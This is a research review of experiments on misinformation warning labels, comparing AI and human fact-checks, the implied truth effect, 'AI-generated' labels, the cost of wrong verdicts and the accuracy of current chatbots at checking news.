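A reader can take a warning fully into account and still believe a story because they trust the outlet. The label in the earlier log-odds example is four times as likely to appear on a false story as on a true one. It lowers an undecided reader's estimate that a story is true from 50% to 20%. If a reader starts at 90% because the story comes from a respected newspaper, the same label lowers the estimate only to 69%, so the reader still thinks the story is probably true.

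A warning can also reduce a reader's trust in the algorithm that issued it. Suppose a reader thinks an algorithm is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). The algorithm then flags a story that the reader is 95% sure is true. A good algorithm would rarely do that, so the reader now gives it only a 22% chance of being good, while belief in the story falls only to 89%. If the reader had given the story a 5% chance of being true, the flag would have raised the algorithm's chance of being good to 63%.

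Renault and colleagues found that the chatbots Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than other posts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had in earlier research. Republicans are therefore probably more likely to see warnings on stories they were inclined to believe. This could partly explain why they trust fact-checkers less, and that distrust could in turn lead them to discount new warnings.

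University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher. In them, 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom saw posts about subjects such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post came from a source with a high or low reputation and had a fact-check from an AI, one from a human or none.

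AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often put more weight on the source's reputation. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. The explanation for conservatives doesn't fit the result very well, because if they trusted humans more, they should have responded more to human fact-checks.

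It is also unclear whether the experiments tested the reputation of news outlets. Shan's (2024) dissertation, *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, includes an earlier version of the study and describes the source as the person posting the news. A reader might rely on a well-regarded poster for different reasons than on a well-regarded newspaper. Shan also found that the AI's advantage among progressives could be larger when the poster had a high reputation. This fits the university's account that human fact-checkers had particular trouble with false claims from trusted sources.

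The samples were small for such a complicated pattern. Two countries, three fact-checking conditions, two levels of reputation and two political groups make 24 combinations. If each participant fell into only one, each combination had about 15 people. Shan reports differences by politics and reputation in both countries, which is somewhat reassuring, but samples this small can't measure those differences precisely.

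### Does an AI verdict outrank an institution?

The title of Hoq and colleagues' paper says that AI credibility signals outrank institutions, but the experiment didn't really test this. ChatGPT told participants whether each headline was accurate. The group shown an institution's labels saw ratings from GroundNews, which classifies news by political leaning (left, right or centre), not accuracy. A fair test would compare ChatGPT with an institution that also judges accuracy, such as PolitiFact.

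Compared with no label, GroundNews labels also raised average perceived accuracy the most, closely followed by ChatGPT's verdicts, though ChatGPT's verdicts did more to increase willingness to share. Neither average is a good measure of ChatGPT's influence, because "accurate" verdicts should raise ratings and "inaccurate" ones should lower them. If the two kinds were equally common and equally persuasive, ChatGPT could change every rating without changing the average.

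The better-supported finding is that ratings tracked ChatGPT's verdicts in every political group. The published F statistics, which compare the variation a factor explains with random variation, give a rough idea of how similar the groups were. Multiplying each by its degrees of freedom gives about 2,495 for the verdict and 42 for political differences in how people responded to it, so by this measure the verdict explained about 60 times as much variation. As noted earlier, though, some of the variation attributed to the verdict may come from the headlines themselves.

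Liberals reacted most strongly to "inaccurate" verdicts, while conservatives' ratings shifted more moderately. Politics mattered more for the GroundNews labels, which were less persuasive for conservatives and lost much of their effect on headlines that went against the reader's politics. The numbers of likes, shares and comments, which the researchers also varied, had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

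### Which political differences hold up?

Researchers fairly consistently find that Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do, and that people usually find false stories more believable when the stories suit their side. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, whether a headline suited participants' politics made more difference than the warnings did. Participants rated headlines that suited their politics 4.27 on average and the others 3.00, counting true and false headlines together.

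Wang and Ophir (2026), in *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, found the same kind of loyalty towards people. They showed 526 participants a post in which a political influencer attacked a news outlet, along with a fact-check from an AI or a human. Whether participants shared the influencer's political identity affected how accurate they found the post, how credible they found the fact-checker, how much they trusted the outlet and whether they would share the post. Crediting the fact-check to AI made it no more effective, even among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic. Explaining how the fact-checking worked did narrow the partisan gap in how credible participants found the fact-checker.

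This loyalty has exceptions. In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, liberals and conservatives both rated politically neutral headlines as more accurate than those from their own side. The researchers didn't separate true headlines from false ones, so the neutral ones may simply have been more plausible.

The difference in trust doesn't reliably lead to a difference in how well labels work. He and colleagues reviewed earlier research and conclude that most studies find political ideology has little or no effect on how well corrections work, although labels from Facebook and Twitter did less to change Republicans' beliefs in some experiments. Where conservatives respond less, their beliefs still generally become more accurate.

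Research has not settled whether conservatives or liberals respond more to an AI warning than to a human one. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher found an advantage for AI among progressives but not among conservatives. Hegemann found an advantage for AI in an experiment that included only Republicans. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm and fact-checker labels in either political group. In some of Chae and Tewksbury's experiments, Republicans saw fact-checks as less politically biased when they knew AI was involved, which would favour AI among conservatives, contrary to Shan and colleagues' result.

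Part of the problem may be that political leaning is a poor measure of the attitude that matters, trust in news organisations. Horne found that AI labels did better than the others among people who distrusted news organisations, but did not find that political leaning reliably changed any label's effect. Whether a sample of conservatives favours AI could therefore depend on how much they trust the press. Shan and colleagues' British participants may also have meant something different by "conservative" than Hegemann's Republicans would.

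The answer may also depend on which AI issues the warning. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, naming the chatbot split responses along party lines for Grok's fact-checks but not for Perplexity's. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Yet telling people about such bias weakened ChatGPT's influence on both parties, with no significant difference between them (p = .40). Neither party seems to have a fixed attitude to AI, and a campaign against a particular system could probably make its warnings less effective with either.

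## What do readers think the label, or its absence, means?

Readers doubt a headline more when its label gives a plain verdict, such as "Rated false", than when the label only calls it "Disputed". Some take a missing label as a sign that a story has passed a check, which can be reasonable if the checks cover much of the news. An "AI-generated" label indicates only how an item was made, but it makes readers doubt true items as well as false ones.

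### False, contested or worth checking?

A reader could take the label "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" to mean that the story is false, that its truth is contested, or that it should be checked. A reader who thinks the label means "false" should reject the story. One who thinks it means "contested" has less reason to reject it, because people dispute many true stories. One who takes it as advice to check, like the student in Cui's interviews who would click on the story, may not change their mind until they have read more.

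Clayton and colleagues tested two label wordings in May 2017, while Facebook was still using its "Disputed" flag. Participants rated nine political headlines, six of them false, from 1 ("Not at all accurate") to 4 ("Very accurate"). Some saw "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under four of the false headlines, some saw "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" there instead, and others saw no tags.

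| Tag | Average rating of false headlines | Share of false headlines called somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% |

The "Disputed" tag lowered belief by 10 points and "Rated false" lowered it by 13, a significant difference (p < .01). Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may leave readers unsure how strongly the platform supports the fact-check. But the wording mattered less than having a tag at all. Neither tag measurably changed willingness to share.

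Weak wording may have made machine-learning warnings slightly less effective. Seo and colleagues, Yaqub and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all tested labels saying that an algorithm disputed the item. "Rated false" would make the effect about a third larger if it helped a machine's label as much as it helped the fact-checkers' label, but the warning would still not be strong. A blunt verdict also suits only a system that is usually right. "Rated false" may be too strong for a score just above a detector's threshold, which "Disputed" describes fairly.

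The experiment can't show how many participants took the tag as advice to check. They saw headlines without articles and had no "unsure" option, so someone who wanted to read more could only choose a rating or skip the question.

### The implied truth effect

If some false stories carry warnings, readers may conclude that stories without warnings are true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argue that even a rational reader would do this to some extent. In their model, the reader starts with some belief about a headline and guesses how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they make mistakes. If the headline has no warning, either fact-checkers haven't examined it or they found no fault with it. Since it may have passed a check, the reader should believe it slightly more than before.

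The model also implies that the effect should disappear if fact-checkers label the stories they find true as well as those they find false, because a missing label would then mean the story hadn't been checked.

The researchers first measured belief, with 5,271 Americans in July and August 2017. Everyone rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no warnings, while the others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief in false headlines was 0.220 in the control group. In the warning group, it was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. Average belief in true headlines was 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the warning group.

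The implied truth effect was statistically significant (p = .001) but tiny, about a third the size of the warning's effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

An early version of the study suggested that people aged 18 to 25 were especially likely to see a missing warning as an endorsement, according to Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*. The article also reported that Trump supporters were more likely than Clinton supporters to believe false headlines without warnings. But in the published analysis, the implied truth effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the age finding may be equally unreliable.

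The second experiment, in February 2019, measured sharing among 1,568 people who said they were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false. This time the warning was hard to miss, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw it on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw the same warnings, plus "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The researchers told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp could mean.

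The table shows the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When participants saw only "FALSE" stamps, they became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect, as the model predicted. It also made participants less likely to think that unstamped headlines had passed a check (16.0%, compared with 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps).

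Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, although the term "implied truth" suggests they were making a mistake. Four of the 20 unstamped headlines in that group were false, or 20%, compared with 50% of all headlines. In the group that saw both stamps, four of the eight unstamped headlines were false, so a missing stamp didn't make a headline any more or less likely to be false.

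The model can't explain why "TRUE" stamps made participants less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was. Perhaps an unverified story looks like a poor choice next to a verified one. A drawback of this remedy is that willingness to share true but unstamped headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could do more harm than good if fact-checkers miss most false stories. They estimate that if fewer than a third of false headlines are labeled, the small rise in belief across the many unlabeled ones will outweigh the larger fall across the few labeled ones. The break-even point is about 26% when calculated from their accuracy ratings, as 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.032), and 32% when calculated from their sharing figures.

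A missing label should be less persuasive when labels are rare, but both calculations assume it is as persuasive as when they are common. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people believe that nobody has checked most headlines.

### How much is a missing label worth?

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 headlines, 300 of them false. A machine scans them all, flagging 180 of the false ones and 35 of the true ones. Human fact-checkers have time to check only a few, and they flag 15 false headlines and no true ones.

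| | Machine | Human fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines flagged | 180 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| True headlines flagged | 35 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
| Chance that a flagged headline is false | 84% | 100% |
| Chance that an unflagged headline is false | 15% | 29% |

To get the last row for any system, let p be the share of headlines that are false, s the share of false headlines that the system flags, and f the share of true headlines that it flags. Then:

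chance that an unflagged headline is false = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the machine doesn't flag a headline, the chance that the headline is false is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.785, or about 15%. That is half the 30% a reader would assume without knowing whether it was flagged. A missing flag from the human fact-checkers barely changes the 30%. A missing machine flag shifts the log-odds by 0.86, about 17 times the 0.05 shift from a missing human flag, even though the humans' flags are more reliable.

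Readers who take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true are therefore partly right when a machine checks every headline, but mostly wrong when a small team of fact-checkers does the labeling. Even with the machine, 120 of the 785 unflagged headlines are false. These may also be the hardest for readers to spot, since a false story that a classifier misses may look ordinary to a person too.

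Readers also need to know how much a system covers, which labels alone don't show. What a missing label means also depends on timing. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to add its tag after fact-checkers disputed a story. During those days, a missing tag on a new story meant almost nothing. A machine that scores posts as they appear could avoid most of that delay.

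Readers show little sign of drawing this distinction between machines and people. While labels were showing in Seo and colleagues' experiments, every headline without one was true. Yet only the fact-checker label seemed to raise belief in unlabelled true headlines, and only in the first experiment. If anything, participants gave too little weight to the absence of a machine label.

### Warnings that make readers doubt true news

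Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make readers more suspicious of true headlines as well as false ones. Some participants in the 2017 experiment by Clayton and colleagues saw a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them, before they saw any headlines. Among participants who saw no tags, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and of true headlines by 0.12, so it didn't make them any better at telling true from false.

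Clayton and colleagues compare this to the "tainted truth" effect in eyewitness research, in which people overcorrect after hearing that they may have been misled and recognise fewer true details.

The tags on individual headlines did not have this side effect. They may even have prevented it, because the general warning did not lower ratings of true headlines among participants who also saw "Rated false" tags (−0.12 + 0.14 = +0.02 points). The tags may have directed people's suspicion toward the tagged headlines. But the researchers tested several interactions, so this one could be due to chance.

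The tags also didn't produce a clear implied truth effect. Belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points when other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when others were tagged "Rated false", but neither increase was significant. This is consistent with Pennycook and colleagues, whose effect on belief comes to about 0.03 points on the same scale. The earlier experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

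A machine-learning warning label points to a particular item, so it should affect how readers judge that item more than how they judge news in general. But a feed full of labels might still make readers wary of everything. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, raise this possibility for labels that say "AI-generated". They cite research in which people who learned about deepfakes became more likely to think that any video was fake, even a real one. In their own two experiments, however, seeing "AI-generated" labels did not significantly reduce participants' trust in the news.

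### Does "AI-generated" mean "untrue"?

The labels made participants doubt the headlines that carried them. In the first experiment, in 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. Some appeared in their original wording, and ChatGPT wrote the others from the article's text. Participants used six-point scales to rate either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them.

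Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 0.17 points on average, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 0.56, so participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines about equally, which suggests it made participants more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. It had a similar effect when the researchers put it on headlines that people had written.

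When there were no labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the quality of its writing wasn't the problem.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers think the label means. Some participants read that the label meant AI had only polished a journalist's text, some that it had written a first draft, and some that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Others got no definition. The label lowered ratings only among people who got no definition (by 0.10 points) and those who read that AI had done everything (0.08). People seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. When asked directly, participants mostly agreed that "AI-generated" meant that AI had written the whole article, but not that it had chosen the topic.

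Readers who think no journalist was involved may reasonably worry about errors. They misunderstand how publishers use AI, and a short explanation was enough to correct this.

### Labels on images

A label about an image's origin can distract readers from whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged news posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct AI labels, and a third saw posts with some labels missing or on the wrong images.

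In the two groups with labels, participants rejected 84.9% of the false claims that came with AI images, compared with 82.1% in the control group. But they also rejected more of the true claims that came with AI images, and believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. Overall, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without them (d′ = 0.41 against 0.47, p = .046).

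The greater belief in false claims with human-made images is the most worrying result, because a genuine photograph can easily support a lie, as when someone posts a picture of an old flood as news of a new one. Participants may have assumed that an unlabelled post had passed some kind of check. That would be an implied truth effect based on a misunderstanding, since the labels didn't indicate whether a claim was true. Or, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest, looking out for AI may have distracted people from older kinds of deception.

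Participants who saw faulty labels believed claims with AI images more often than those who saw correct labels, whether the claims were true or false, which is further evidence that people were following the labels. Despite these problems, 75.7% of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan compared a label disclosing AI use with an explicit warning. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with authentic photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each picture had happened. Three of the six AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another. The labels lowered belief by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations.

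The text under both labels explained that the post contained media generated with AI, and the "Misleading" label added that it might mislead. Participants may have responded mainly to the shared text, so the result doesn't show that readers see no difference between the two words. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "AI-generated" by 0.14, so the wording can matter.

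Doubting the event was also more reasonable here than doubting a labelled headline would be, because an AI-generated picture is poor evidence that the event it shows took place, while an AI-written headline can still be accurate.

Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. Three of the nine unlabelled images were AI-made, compared with six of the twelve images overall, so participants were again right to trust unlabelled posts a little more. The rise was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for AI images. A larger rise for authentic photographs would be good news, but the study was too small to show that the two rises differed.

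### A label that made false posts more believable

Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* reports a 2024 study in which 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight social media posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four accurate and four misleading. A random selection carried a red label reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of misleading ones.

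This conflicts with the other experiments on false items. The table shows how belief changed in each one.

| Experiment | Labelled true items | Labelled false items | Unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, headlines | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues, claims with images | Lower | Lower | Higher for false claims, no clear change for true ones |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, images | Not tested | Lower | Slightly higher |
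| Lin and Zhang, science posts | Lower | Higher | No label-free group to compare |

All three experiments that labeled true items "AI-generated" found that people believed them less. This is the best-supported result, and it is a drawback of labeling if publishers use AI for accurate work.

Lin and Zhang attribute their result to the machine heuristic. They suggest that the label made misleading posts seem objective and factual, but made accurate posts seem to lack human expertise and care. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West, which could explain why Western studies haven't found the same result. Participants' attitudes offer some support for this, since the label helped misleading posts less among people with negative views of AI, though only when the posts were about food, not disease.

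A simpler possibility is that participants took "AI-generated" to mean something like "contested", and the label just made them less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 in a pilot test and misleading ones that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5, so this uncertainty would move ratings towards the middle of the scale, down for accurate posts and up for misleading ones. It can't fully explain the effects of such labels, because Altay and Gilardi's participants also believed true headlines much more than false ones, and the label lowered their ratings of both.

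Lin and Zhang used only four misleading posts on two topics, so the result could also depend on those particular posts. They found no significant sign of this, but acknowledge that they had too few posts to test it well. They propose, but did not test, adding a second label saying that nobody has independently verified the information. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI-generated content as false, and in their experiment a "false" label had about three times the effect of an "AI-generated" label.

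## What happens when the warning is wrong?

Readers often follow a wrong verdict, though not as often as they follow a right one. An imperfect machine can therefore still help them on balance, as long as it confirms true stories as well as flagging false ones. ChatGPT seldom confirmed true stories in 2023, and its fact-checks did not help readers. Models with web search are now much more accurate, but each remaining mistake could do more damage.

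### Experiments in which the machine can err

Many of the experiments described so far labeled only false items, so the labels were never wrong. In these experiments, over-reliance (following a label even when it is wrong) looks the same as good judgment.

To tell the two apart, researchers need a machine that judges both true and false items and gets some of each wrong. They can show people the verdicts of a real system, but it may make only a few mistakes of the kind they want to study. They can also make up a system and plant as many mistakes as they like in its verdicts, but those mistakes may be on stories that no real system would get wrong.

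### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

DeVerna and colleagues tested real ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. They asked the model whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true, and three of the researchers sorted its answers into "true", "unsure" and "false". The table shows how the fact-checks changed the proportion of participants who believed a headline, or who would share it, compared with a control group that saw none.

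| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 points |
| True, "unsure" | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 points | Not significant |
| False, "unsure" | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |
| False, called false | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

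Both significant effects on belief were harmful. They involved only six of the 40 headlines but account for 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment reported earlier, though that fall could itself be chance. The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false contributed 4 × 12.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 2.6 points, and the two false headlines it was unsure about contributed 0.9. On sharing, one good effect and one bad effect nearly cancelled out, and discernment fell by only 0.4 points.

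### What "unsure" did

The rise in belief after an "unsure" verdict is surprising because earlier research cited by DeVerna and colleagues suggests that people may read an uncertain fact-check as a sign that a claim is false.

In this set of headlines, though, "unsure" was a fairly good sign that a headline was true. ChatGPT gave that verdict to 13 of the 20 true headlines and only two of the 20 false ones. Someone who rejected the headlines ChatGPT called false and accepted all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. If "unsure" counts as a mistake, ChatGPT itself was right about only 21, or 52.5%.

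Participants probably hadn't worked this out. If they had, they should also have become more likely to believe the 13 true headlines with "unsure" verdicts, but their belief in those headlines did not rise significantly. The wording could be responsible instead, since ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which might make a doubtful story sound more plausible. But the effect was measured on two headlines, and another pair might have given a different result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points.

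### Why the human fact-checks did better

The human fact-checks in the same experiment raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. The researchers told participants in this group only that they would see fact-checking information, not who had written it, so the experiment didn't test whether people trust other people more than they trust ChatGPT.

The two kinds of fact-check also differed in content. Each human fact-check first stated whether the claim was true or false, then commented on the publisher's reputation and gave brief supporting details. All were correct, and none gave an uncertain verdict. The researchers added the human fact-check group at the request of reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the other groups' data.

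A rough calculation shows how much of the gap could come from the verdicts alone. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and lowered belief in false ones by about 2.4. Suppose ChatGPT's correct verdicts had been exactly as persuasive, its harmful verdicts had the effects in the table, and "unsure" did nothing to true headlines. Then:

change in belief in true headlines = (3 × 15.6 − 4 × 12.8) ÷ 20 ≈ −0.2

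change in belief in false headlines = (2 × 9.1 − 18 × 2.4) ÷ 20 ≈ −1.3

Even if readers had found ChatGPT as convincing as the human fact-checkers when it was right, its mixture of verdicts would have raised discernment by only about 1.1 points, removing nearly all of the 18-point benefit. The mixture accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. The rest could come from distrust of ChatGPT, its vaguer wording, the year between the two rounds or chance.

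### When readers choose whether to look

Another group could click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict, which is closer to how people use chatbots. They opened fact-checks about as often for true headlines as for false ones. Roughly half of the group opened nearly all of the fact-checks, averaging 36.7 out of 40, while the others averaged 7.5.

When participants opened the fact-check, they were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline, even if ChatGPT had correctly called it false. They were also more willing to share headlines of every kind, including false ones.

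This doesn't mean that reading the verdicts made people more gullible. Participants who opened nearly every fact-check accounted for about five in six of those opened, and the other participants accounted for about nine in ten of those left closed. The comparison is therefore mostly between two groups of people, who may have held different beliefs from the start. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their opinion or see whether the AI was wrong.

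It is fairer to compare everyone who had the button with the control group, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. In that comparison, the button made almost no difference. Discernment fell by 0.3 points for belief and 0.7 points for sharing, and neither drop was significant.

### An algorithm that was wrong 30% of the time

Tafur and Sarkar had 40 people judge 40 short articles, half of which came with a verdict of "real" or "fake" from a fictional algorithm. Six of the 20 verdicts each participant saw were deliberately wrong, three on fake articles and three on real ones. The table shows how often participants judged the articles correctly.

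| | Fake articles | Real articles | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Correct verdict | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Wrong verdict | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |

When the algorithm was wrong, participants agreed with it 57.8% of the time. This figure overstates the algorithm's influence, because participants misjudged 39.5% of articles without any help. The wrong verdicts therefore led to about 18 more wrong answers per 100.

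Correct verdicts raised accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, 18.4 points. Since correct verdicts were more common, the algorithm helped overall:

0.7 × 18.4 − 0.3 × 18.0 ≈ 12.9 − 5.4 = 7.5 points

This matches the rise from 60.5% to 68% that Tafur and Sarkar observed. If readers responded the same way to any algorithm, one that was right just under half the time would neither improve nor worsen their judgments overall.

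The break-even point differs between fake and real articles. For fake ones, a correct verdict gained 22.7 points and a wrong one lost 12.2, so an algorithm would break even if it were right 35% of the time. For real ones, a correct verdict gained 14.1 points and wrongly calling the article fake lost 23.8, the larger of the two losses, so the algorithm would have to be right 63% of the time to break even.

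These figures are approximate. Each participant saw only three wrong verdicts of each kind, and the calculation assumes that the articles with wrong verdicts were no harder to judge than the rest.

Participants sometimes relied on the algorithm too much, but they also doubted some of its correct verdicts. Someone who always followed it would have scored 70%, slightly more than the 68% participants scored by also using their own judgment. Accepting every verdict would have corrected more of their mistakes than it would have added.

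### Why one experiment found a benefit and the other didn't

An algorithm that was right 70% of the time helped readers judge news, but ChatGPT, which identified 90% of false headlines, did not. The next table compares how their verdicts changed the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

| | Tafur and Sarkar's algorithm | ChatGPT 3.5 | Human fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true items it confirmed | 70% | 15% | 100% |
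| Gain from confirming a true item | 14.1 | Not significant | 15.6 |
| Gain from flagging a false item | 22.7 | Not significant | 2.4 |
| Loss from calling a true item false | 23.8 | 12.8 | No such mistakes |

ChatGPT's mistakes did less damage than the fictional algorithm's, but it still failed to help because its correct verdicts brought so little gain. Nearly all of those verdicts were on false headlines, where even the human fact-checks, which were never wrong, brought a gain of only 2.4 points. The large gains in that experiment came from confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines.

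The calculation doesn't explain why flagging false items worked so much better in Tafur and Sarkar's study. Their participants may have had more room to improve, and a short verdict is easier to take in than ChatGPT's prose.

### Would readers do better by judging first?

If readers follow wrong verdicts and ignore right ones, a platform could hide the AI's verdict until they have judged the story themselves, then combine their answers with the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets, including the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

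In all ten datasets, which also covered medical images, deepfakes and online reviews, this method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. When correct advice contradicted people's own opinions, they accepted it only 34% of the time. The second person, judging alone, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

The method is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, but the independent second person voted against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, partly because people and machines tend to get the same cases wrong. The method therefore works best when the AI is usually right, as it was in 77% of cases across the ten datasets.

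If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, the method's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The first term is the chance that the first person and the machine are both right. The others cover the cases in which only one of them is right and the second person correctly breaks the tie. With Tafur and Sarkar's figures (h = 0.605 and m = 0.7), the formula gives 70.1%, which is a little better than the 68% participants achieved with advice but about the same as following the algorithm every time.

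The method would be a poor choice for readers who can barely tell true from false. In the COVID-19 experiments by Lu and colleagues, people were right about 51.5% of the time and the AI 75%. Combining them would give 64% accuracy by the formula, well below the AI alone.

For the political headlines, the method's advantage over showing ChatGPT's verdicts was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 9.9, so it may not have helped at all. It also needed a second person for 48% of the headlines. But Berger and colleagues counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so ChatGPT's 13 "unsure" answers about true headlines became 13 votes against them. Under the two ways of counting "unsure" described above, ChatGPT was right either 52.5% or 85% of the time. If readers were right 60% of the time (an invented figure), the formula would give 61% with the lower score and 77% with the higher one. The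 85% is flattering because it uses a rule chosen after seeing the answers, but a system that can say "unsure" should at least be able to abstain.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, people who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict ended up no more accurate than those who saw it at once. The improvement comes from combining the answers by a fixed rule instead of leaving the final decision to the individual reader. A platform could do this by collecting judgments from some readers before anyone sees a label, then showing everyone else the combined verdict. This would also keep the early judgments independent, which matters because a crowd that has already seen a wrong label often fails to correct it.

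### How accurate are models now?

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was "now outdated" (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). It could not search the web, and the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, which may be why it was unsure about so many of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem".

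Chatbots answer questions about recent news much more accurately when they can search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026 about stories the BBC had published the same day. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0%. With search turned off, accuracy dropped to between 51% and 61%. The best systems' accuracy also fell 11 to 13% when they had to answer without a list of options. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the search found the wrong source or nothing useful.

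These questions asked about details of real events, which is easier than judging a claim that may be false. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the question, the models' accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A reader who asks a chatbot about a false headline is asking this sort of question. ChatGPT 3.5 never called a false headline true in the 2023 experiment, so that experiment could not measure the harm from such a mistake. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, marking a fake article as real lowered participants' accuracy from 63% to 50.8%.

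The best evidence on how well models check claims comes from *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 4,392 claims about news from November 2025. The models received evidence from the web and had to call each claim real, fake or ambiguous. With evidence from up to three days after the headline, the open model Qwen3-235B was right 82.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 81.0% and GPT-5.2 77.3%. A third of the claims were ambiguous by design, which probably makes the test harder than sorting true from false.

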